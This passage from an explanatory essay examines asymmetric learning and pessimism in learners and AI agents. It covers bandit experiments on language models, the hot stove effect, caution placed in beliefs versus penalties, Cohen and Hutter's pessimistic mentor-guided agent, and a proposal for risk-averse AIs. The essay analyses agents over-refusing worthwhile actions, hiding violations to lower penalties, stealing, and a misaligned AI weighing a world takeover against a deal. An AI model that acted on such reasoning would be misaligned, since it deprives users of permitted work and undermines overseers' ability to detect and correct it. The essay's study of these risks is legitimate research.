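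Staying after a loss can be sensible, though. A player who is 90% sure of having the 80% planet should still be 69% sure after one loss. Gemini switched less than half as often as people and lost slightly fewer coins. But DeepSeek won only 84 of 250 trials when the odds changed in a fixed order, while a player choosing at random would win about 125.

Low switching doesn't establish asymmetric learning either. Wang and colleagues fitted separate step sizes for wins and losses. DeepSeek's were 0.14 for wins and 0.03 for losses, while Gemini's were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. In this model, Gemini's persistence came from a strong tendency to pick whichever planet currently looked better, even by a little. In a second model, a win on one planet also counted as a loss on the other, and vice versa, and Gemini's step sizes became 0.38 and 0.15. The same choices can therefore look symmetric or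 asymmetric depending on the model used to analyze them, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading the fitted values as direct measurements.

### Unbiased learners can look biased

*Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) raises a more serious objection to this way of measuring asymmetry. An ideal learner that starts with no idea how often a machine pays, and follows the rules of probability exactly, also fits the update formula. Its step size after t outcomes is 1/(t + 3) for both good and bad news. The first outcome moves its estimate a third of the way toward that outcome, the tenth a twelfth, and the 24th about 4%.

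Godara simulated such learners and then analysed their choices in the usual way, with constant step sizes. The analysis showed a preference for good news about the chosen option and for bad news about the other one, although the simulated learners had neither preference.

The error arises because both kinds of learner rarely switch. The ideal learner stops switching because late losses hardly affect its estimates. A biased learner with constant steps stops switching because it discounts losses from the option it prefers, which widens the gap between its estimates for the two options. If the analysis allows only constant steps, bias is the best available explanation for the lack of switching.

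Godara then compared several models on data from people who saw the results of both options. After a correction for the number of adjustable parameters, the ideal learner scored best on average, at 22.1 against 23.3 for a model with confirmation bias (lower is better). Scores varied between people by more than 10 points, so the two models are nearly tied. Godara suggests that a mixture of real bias and shrinking steps may describe people better, and doesn't conclude that they are ideal learners.

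Two studies of people suggest that an apparent preference for good news can depend on the model used to analyze their choices. In *Learning From Success or Failure?*, the preference vanished when the analysis let learning rates change over time. The simple model fit 55 participants better and the time-varying model fit 54 better, so the data don't show which is right. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, the preference disappeared when the analysis allowed for a gradually strengthening habit of repeating earlier choices.

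The objection also bears on the small networks that Schubert and colleagues trained purely to earn as much as possible in the casino tasks. These networks showed the same asymmetries as Claude, which Schubert and colleagues take as a sign that asymmetric updating is rational in such tasks. But networks trained this way come close to the ideal learner, and Godara's simulations show the ideal learner being misdiagnosed as asymmetric. It is unclear whether the same error could produce a gap as wide as 0.87 against 0.10.

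Godara proposes a test to distinguish a biased learner from an ideal one. After many trials with two machines that both pay half the time, an ideal learner should value each at about 50%, while a biased learner should value its favourite well above that. The experimenter then trains the person separately on a third machine, which pays at a rate between 50% and the biased learner's estimate for its favourite, and offers a choice between the new machine and the favourite. The ideal learner should choose the new machine, and the biased learner should choose the favourite. A similar test would work on a language model.

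### The hot stove effect

A learner can also become too cautious without any asymmetry in its updates, through the hot stove effect. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named it after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, but won't jump on a cold one either. A learner that underrates an option avoids it, so the mistake goes uncorrected, whereas overrating gets corrected because the learner keeps choosing the option and finds out its actual value.

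Suppose an action has a 95% chance of earning 1 and a 5% chance of losing 9, for an average of 0.50. An agent keeps an exact average of its results and gives up for good if that average drops below zero. A loss on any of the first nine attempts is enough to make it give up, and the chance of that is 37%. With unlimited attempts, the chance that it eventually gives up is 47%, even though it calculates its average correctly and the action is worth taking.

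Asymmetric updating makes this worse. Suppose an agent correctly estimates a 5% risk, stops acting if its estimate exceeds 10%, and uses a step size of 0.05 for good news. With k = 1, one harm raises its estimate to 9.75% and it continues. With k = 4, the same harm raises the estimate to 24% and it stops. The estimate then stays at 24%, because the agent no longer sees the safe outcomes that would have lowered it towards 17%. The formula for the limiting estimate applies only if the learner keeps acting, so it can understate how pessimistic a real agent becomes.

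By the same reasoning, discounting bad news may help the agent. With k = 1/4, one harm would raise the estimate only to 6.2%, and the agent would be less likely to quit too soon. Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning also reduces the bias against risky and unfamiliar options. They add that it also makes the learner more likely to stay with options that really are bad.

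Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that sampling an option less after a poor start is enough to produce the effect, even if the learner doesn't avoid the option completely. In his example, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner's expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of such learners end up with an average below zero.

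The bias arises because later evidence dilutes a good first impression more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1 and the learner takes ten more samples, the expected final average falls to 1/6. If they average −1 and the learner takes only one more, the expected final average is −2/3. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and fades as samples accumulate. It reverses if the learner samples more after a bad start, as an engineer might by running extra tests on whatever failed first.

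An ideal learner avoids part of the problem by giving less weight to small samples. Denrell shows that the average belief of many such learners matches the average true value of the options they face. But in the standard case of bell-shaped distributions, more than half of them still end up with beliefs below that average, and a minority with higher beliefs bring the average up.

### How strong is the hot stove effect?

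Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested the effect on 42 students in Kyoto. Each student chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times and saw only the result of the button they pressed. One button always gave 3 points, and the other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2.

The hot stove effect should push people away from the risky button, since a few early zeros can lead them to avoid it. But people also tend to rely on small samples of their experience, which often contain no zeros because zeros are rare, and this should push them towards the risky button. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 48 people chose the risky button 63% of the time. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, and he concludes that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

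When the risky button instead paid 32 points 10% of the time, both tendencies should have discouraged the students from choosing it. They chose it 22% of the time, compared with 28% in the earlier experiment, although its average payoff was again 3.2 points.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. The individual results for the first pair of buttons are more informative. Four students pressed the better button only once or twice in 400 attempts, far too few to learn what it was worth, and another two never pressed it. The hot stove effect can't explain those two, because they never had a bad result from that button.

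A cleaner test would show some participants what the other button would have paid. They would then keep learning about an option even while avoiding it, so the hot stove effect should disappear. Fujikawa notes that people underweight rare bad outcomes most clearly in experiments with this kind of full feedback, which fits the idea that the hot stove effect hides that tendency in experiments without it. An AI agent in a simulator can retry a dangerous action thousands of times, or learn from records of other agents that tried it, but an agent that learns only from its own choices, like the students, stops learning about an action once it avoids it.

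### A possible cost: pessimism about everything

Some researchers think a strong bias towards bad news may play a part in depression. *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding* (Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea from a suggestion by Bennett and Niv. In many studies, depressed people learn less than others from good outcomes, but about as much or more from bad ones, which amounts to a high k. A learner with a high k expects too little from any situation with uncertain rewards, and this could appear as low mood. It also avoids risks, as depressed people tend to do, and avoidance may in turn help to prolong the depression.

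Botvinick and colleagues propose a mechanism in the brain. Cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, differ in how strongly they respond to good and bad surprises. Each group of cells may therefore learn its own expectile, so that together they represent the whole range of possible rewards. If depression mainly silenced the cells that respond more strongly to good surprises, the remaining cells' predictions would be pessimistic. Simulations of this loss reproduced low expectations, weaker responses to reward and aversion to risk.

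This hypothesis connects earlier findings and adds no new experimental data. Botvinick and colleagues say its most speculative part is the claim that depression affects the optimistic cells in particular. Even so, the simulations illustrate a drawback that follows from the mathematics alone. A high k lowers a learner's expectations wherever rewards vary, even where there is nothing to fear.

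## Is it better to put caution in beliefs or in penalties?

If an agent can estimate risks well, it is usually better to put caution in the penalties than in the beliefs. In a simple choice, a pessimistic belief leads to the same refusals as a larger penalty, but the belief also affects every other decision that depends on it. Pessimistic beliefs are easier to justify when the agent doesn't know the risks and can't safely find out.

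### When the two come to the same thing

Take an agent that learns by asymmetric updating, with a learning-rate ratio of k. If the true probability of a violation is p, its estimate x settles where the odds are k times too high:

x/(1 − x) = kp/(1 − p)

The agent acts if the loss it expects, xL, is smaller than the gain it expects, (1 − x)g. Dividing both sides by 1 − x and substituting the true odds gives

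kpL < (1 − p)g

An agent with accurate beliefs and a penalty of kL follows exactly this rule. The table applies the rule to an action with a 5% true risk and a gain of 1.

| Agent | Estimated risk | Penalty | Expected reward from acting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | 5% | 9 | 0.50 | Act |
| Pessimistic beliefs (k = 4) | 17% | 9 | −0.74 | Refuse |
| Accurate beliefs, larger penalty | 5% | 36 | −0.85 | Refuse |

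If a violation really does 9 units of damage, both refusals give up 0.50 on average. Moving caution from penalties to beliefs therefore doesn't eliminate over-caution.

The two cautious agents put slightly different values on acting, so they would act at different rates if they chose partly at random. At a temperature of 1, the pessimistic agent would act 32% of the time and the heavily penalised one 30%. But both change their preference at the same true risk, 2.7%.

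McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, analyse a similar model of noisy choice. They show that an agent will avoid the worse of two errors more often if it becomes more convinced that the danger is present, that the error is serious, or that the two errors differ in severity at all. Many combinations of these changes produce the same behaviour, so a developer who only sees an agent refuse can't tell whether its beliefs or its penalty caused the refusal.

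The match is less exact when a violation doesn't cancel the gain, as when a destructive command also finishes the task. The pessimistic agent then behaves like an accurate one with a penalty of g + k(L − g), which is 33 in this example instead of 36. If L is smaller than g, no amount of pessimism will stop the agent, because pessimism can raise the probability of a violation only to 100%. With a reward of 10 for the task and a penalty of 2, the agent will run the command even when it is certain that the command is destructive.

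### Where they differ

These differences are arguments from simple arithmetic, not results of experiments that compared the two methods.

A penalty changes what an agent does about a risk, while a biased belief also changes what it tells people. Suppose an operator can pay 1 for a safeguard that removes the risk of a violation costing 9. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 11%. An agent that correctly reports a 5% risk saves the operator from buying it. An agent that multiplies the odds by four reports 17%, and the operator spends 1 to prevent an average loss of 0.45. If a second system receives that report and multiplies the odds by four again, the original 5% becomes 46%.

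Pessimism about a danger makes an agent hold back only if holding back is the safe response to that danger. Suppose a medical system recommends surgery when the chance of a disease is above 10%. If it overestimates a 5% chance as 17%, it will recommend surgery when it shouldn't. A larger penalty for surgical harm would make it recommend surgery less often.

A bias also persists when the stakes change. Suppose a designer moves an agent to a test system, where the harm from a violation is 1 instead of 9, and lowers L to match (which usually means retraining, unless the agent reports its risk estimates). An agent with accurate beliefs will now accept any risk below 50%, but one with k = 4 will still refuse any risk above 20%. The designer could correct the biased estimate by dividing its odds by four, which turns 17% back into 5%. That works only if the estimate has had time to settle. An agent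 that started at 5%, saw one harm and then stopped acting may be stuck at 24%, which the same correction turns into 7%.

Putting caution in beliefs has an advantage over putting it in penalties when the agent can hide its violations, because it gives the agent less incentive to hide them. Suppose hiding cuts the chance of detection from 50% to 1%. For an agent with accurate beliefs, this reduces the expected penalty by 4.4 when L is 9 and by 17.6 when L is 36. An agent with L = 9 and k = 4 estimates the two chances of detection as 80% and 4%, so it expects hiding to reduce the penalty by 6.9. This is much less than the 17.6 under the larger penalty, but still more than the 4.4 for an unbiased agent with the same L.

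Neither method clearly makes learning steadier. Large penalties make returns more variable, and large belief updates after bad news make estimates fluctuate. Both agents also stop acting at the same level of risk, so either can suffer from the hot stove effect, in which an agent that stops acting gets no new evidence to correct an overly pessimistic estimate.

### Did evolution bias beliefs or only behaviour?

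Psychologists and biologists have argued over a similar choice. According to error management theory, if one kind of error has done more harm than another over many generations, natural selection favours a bias towards the less harmful error. Smoke alarms are designed on the same principle, so they sometimes go off when someone burns toast.

*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) gives the example of an animal that sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes. The penalty is 1 for jumping away from a stick and 50 for ignoring a snake. Haselton and Nettle calculate that the animal should treat the object as a snake even if a stick is over five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees.

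The action threshold gives the same answer without biased beliefs. Combining the evidence with the scarcity of snakes gives a probability of about 2% that the object is a snake. Jumping is worthwhile above 1/(1 + 50), which is also about 2%. An animal with accurate beliefs can therefore be right to jump even when it is 98% sure that it is looking at a stick.

McKay and Efferson raise this objection to Haselton and Nettle, who define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if" it were true, and so treat belief and behaviour as the same thing. Selection may favour jumping away from something that might be a snake without favouring the belief that it is one. McKay and Efferson imagine George Clooney in a bar, willing to approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of the women are interested, he will approach all of them and be rejected 98%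 of the time. He will look very overconfident even though his beliefs are accurate.

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, also separates beliefs from penalties. Probabilities describe how likely the outcomes are, utilities describe how good or bad they are, and the best action has the highest average utility. People tend to expect an approaching sound to arrive sooner than it does, and Haselton and Nettle explain that it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it is better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and then get ready early. They think a biased estimate can be useful only if something rules out the accurate one, for example if the brain circuits needed for accuracy would use too much energy.

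In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) suggest several such obstacles. Forming a biased belief may take fewer resources or less time than careful calculation. A bias may also be easier to evolve from existing parts of the brain, or evolution may be unable to reach the best solution without first passing through worse ones. But they warn that a bias suited to ancestral dangers can cause harm once the dangers change.

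Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) accept in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that biased beliefs can be optimal, but they consider recent explanations of these beliefs incomplete. They want a closer account of how the mechanisms that produce behaviour limit what evolution can achieve.

Better information can also make a bias unnecessary. In the simulations in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups*, individuals deciding alone or in small cooperative groups evolved an initial bias towards the choice that avoids the more harmful error. Large groups did not, because they were accurate enough without it.

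Most of these obstacles hardly apply to someone designing an AI agent. The designer can set L directly, and a computer can compare a probability with a threshold almost instantly. However, the agent's estimates may still be wrong. If a designer knows that an agent underestimates the odds of harm fourfold, it is sensible to multiply its estimated odds by four, but this makes the agent's beliefs accurate rather than pessimistic.

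Human biases also depend heavily on the subject. Haselton and Nettle note that people readily fear snakes and spiders but not electrical outlets, which are now much more dangerous. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when driving, but not when riding as passengers. If evolution biased beliefs, it seems to have done so separately for different kinds of danger and opportunity. A single k is much cruder because it applies to all bad news.

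### Testing beliefs and payoffs separately

Biased behaviour alone does not show that a belief is biased. McKay and Efferson discuss an experiment by Wilke and Barrett in which people searched for fruit and other resources on a computer and, after each hit or miss, predicted the next result. They tended to predict streaks, although the results were as random as coin tosses and both kinds of mistake had equal consequences. This does not establish a false belief, because no strategy beats guessing on a fair coin, so someone who knew the results were random would have lost nothing by predicting streaks. A better test would make accurate and biased beliefs lead to different choices, with money at stake.

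In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr ran an experiment that tried to influence people's payoffs and beliefs separately. They changed the payoffs by making one error cost more than the other. They tried to change beliefs with a prime, a cue meant to trigger a tendency to see intentional agents behind events. Their results support the conclusion that unequal costs lead people to make the costlier error less often and the other error more often. The prime had no detectable effect on choices.

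This is some evidence that changing payoffs is a more dependable way to change behaviour than changing beliefs, but the comparison isn't fair. The prime may have been too weak to change anyone's beliefs, and the experimenters didn't set k to make participants update asymmetrically.

In their model, a bias in beliefs can also be hard to detect because people who already expect unreliable evidence don't notice how often the warnings are wrong. The bias does the most damage in that case. Suppose people in safe surroundings think that warning signs are right 90% of the time. They should see a false warning 10% of the time, but a bias makes them see one 20% of the time. Their average estimate of the danger rises if it starts below one in eight, but if it starts higher, it falls despite the bias. If they instead think the signs are right 60% of the time, and the bias raises false warnings from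 40% to 60%, their average estimate rises from any starting point short of certainty.

Changes in L affect choices most when L is small. With g = 1, raising L from 1 to 3 lowers the action threshold from 50% to 25%, while raising L from 51 to 53 lowers the threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Researchers could test the two approaches directly by training one group of AI agents with k = 4 and L = 9 and another with k = 1 and L = 36. In theory, both groups should refuse at the same true risk. Researchers could then compare how quickly the groups learn, how accurately they report risks, how often they hide violations, and what happens when L changes.

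### Planning for the worst plausible world

The strongest argument for pessimism concerns dangers that an agent has never encountered. A violation penalty requires someone to define the violation, and asymmetric updating requires bad news to learn from, so neither helps with a disaster that nobody anticipated and that has not yet happened.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent for this problem. It starts with a large collection of world-models, each predicting what will follow from any course of action. It gives each model a probability and updates these by the ordinary rules of probability as evidence arrives. To choose an action, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed share β, such as 95%. It then scores each policy by its expected return under whichever of those models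 is worst for that policy, and finds the policy with the highest score.

This differs from asymmetric updating in two ways. The agent is pessimistic only when it plans, so its probabilities remain unbiased, and much of the pessimism fades with experience. Suppose the agent has two equally probable models of an action, one with a 5% risk of harm and one with a 20% risk. The designer has set g = 1 and L = 9, so the action is worth taking if the risk is below 10%.

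| Experience | Probability of the 5% model | Average estimate of risk | Risk used for planning (β = 95%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 12.5% | 20% | Refuse |
| 1 harm in 20 trials | 87% | 7.0% | 20% | Refuse |
| 2 harms in 40 trials | 98% | 5.3% | 5% | Act |

After 40 trials, the 5% model has more than 95% of the probability, so the agent drops the other model. An asymmetric learner with k = 4 would still estimate the risk at about 17%, on average, after 40,000 trials.

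An agent that refuses to act can't collect those trials itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, who can provide some of them. At each step, the agent may ask the mentor to choose the action. To decide whether to ask, it randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, in proportion to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

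Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least about as much as the mentor would, and that its probability of asking for help falls towards zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, the agent's collection includes a model that matches the real world perfectly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as the event hasn't occurred, no evidence can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent plans for. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks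 the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and c is the initial probability of the catastrophe model divided by w. If w is 10% and c is 1%, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. The agent then has to plan for models it considers extremely unlikely. Letting the mentor act for a while first can raise w and loosen the requirement.

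The guarantee covers catastrophes that nobody can describe in advance, which no penalty can cover. But the proof doesn't depend on the event being bad, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster will also avoid a new kind of success that is about as complex to describe, unless the mentor achieves it first. By design, the agent stays doubtful about unprecedented actions even as its doubts about familiar ones fade with experience. The theorem restricts only the agent, so the mentor can still cause a disaster.

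The agent can also run only with very simple collections of models. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep its advantages. Their results about reward and asking for help hold only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that a more extreme rule, always maximising the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

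### Can caution make an agent refuse free evidence?

An over-cautious agent often needs more information, so it matters whether caution makes it less willing to look. Caution does not have this effect on an agent that maximises expected utility. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and expects to do strictly better if the evidence might change its choice.

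Some philosophers think that a rational person can be more cautious than expected-utility theory allows. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) examines Lara Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In the paper's main example, a gamble's value is the value of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. The table applies this rule to four lotteries with 100 tickets, assuming the person values each extra dollar equally.

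| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 | 990 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 | 12 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 | 20 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C, as this theory predicts. An expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences, because the two options in each pair pay the same on tickets 12–100, so those tickets shouldn't affect the choice.

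Suppose someone choosing between A and B can find out whether their ticket is among the first 11. If it is, B is worth 1,653 to them and A only 1,000, so they will choose B. If it isn't, both lotteries pay $1,000. Looking first therefore amounts to choosing B, which they currently value less than A, so they refuse to look, even though B pays $90 more on average.

Buchak suggested that this refusal might be a sensible way to pursue one's goals but a fault in someone trying to form accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow disagree, arguing that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for someone who cares only about accuracy. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or reject this kind of caution.

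Asymmetric updating can have the same effect when an agent uses it to learn the value of gambles. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a prize is available. If it is, the agent can take 1 for certain or a 70% chance of 2. If it isn't, the agent gets nothing. With k = 4, the agent values the 70% chance of 2 at 0.74, so it would take the certain 1 if it knew the prize was available. Looking at the coin first therefore gives it a 50% chance of 1, which it values at 0.20. Committing to the gamble without looking gives it a 35% chance of 2, which it values at 0.24, so it prefers not to look.

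A larger penalty never gives an agent that maximises expected reward a reason to turn down free and safe evidence, because Good's theorem applies whatever the rewards are. The agent may still avoid information that is risky to collect. An agent with either kind of extra caution might keep itself from turning down free and safe evidence by making a plan in advance, but it would have to stick to the plan even when it later preferred something else.

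### Caution about resources

Caution can also come from how much an agent values large gains. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, even though it estimates the probability correctly. The proposal's main example gives wealth of w dollars a utility of

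u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

With this function, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $394 has a utility of 0.98, while all the resources in the universe have a utility of just under 1.

The aim is to make deals possible with an AI system whose goals turn out to be harmful. Suppose it has a 50% chance of successfully taking over the world, and gets nothing if it fails. If it valued every dollar equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe in exchange for cooperating. With the utility function above, $394, or about 10 cents a day spread over time, is enough even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay.

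Training might produce this behaviour by changing the system's beliefs instead of its values, for example by leading it to believe, wrongly, that extra money is useless. Forethought considers this unlikely, because a system with seriously mistaken beliefs about resources would do badly in the rest of its training. This is conjecture, but it gives good reason to expect training to favour accurate beliefs when they are useful for many tasks.

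Caution about resources also interferes less with ordinary work than a high k does. If the 0.01 in the formula is replaced by 0.000001, the system is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but it would still choose a 51% chance of about $4 million over a 50% chance of taking over the world. A learner with a high k undervalues every uncertain reward, however small.

The familiar problems return if the caution is too strong. A designer who made the system too risk-averse, to prevent a takeover, would encourage petty theft. Suppose the system can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when the risk-aversion parameter is 0.01. Above about 0.07 it steals, because it then values $10 so highly that the better odds outweigh the larger payoff.

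Risk aversion can also bring back over-caution. A risk-averse system that cares about human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. Forethought proposes combining risk aversion with following instructions and respecting rules, rather than with maximising welfare.

The proposal also depends on behaviour carrying over from small gambles to enormous ones, because nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to take over the world. Forethought reports that in its initial experiments with language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.
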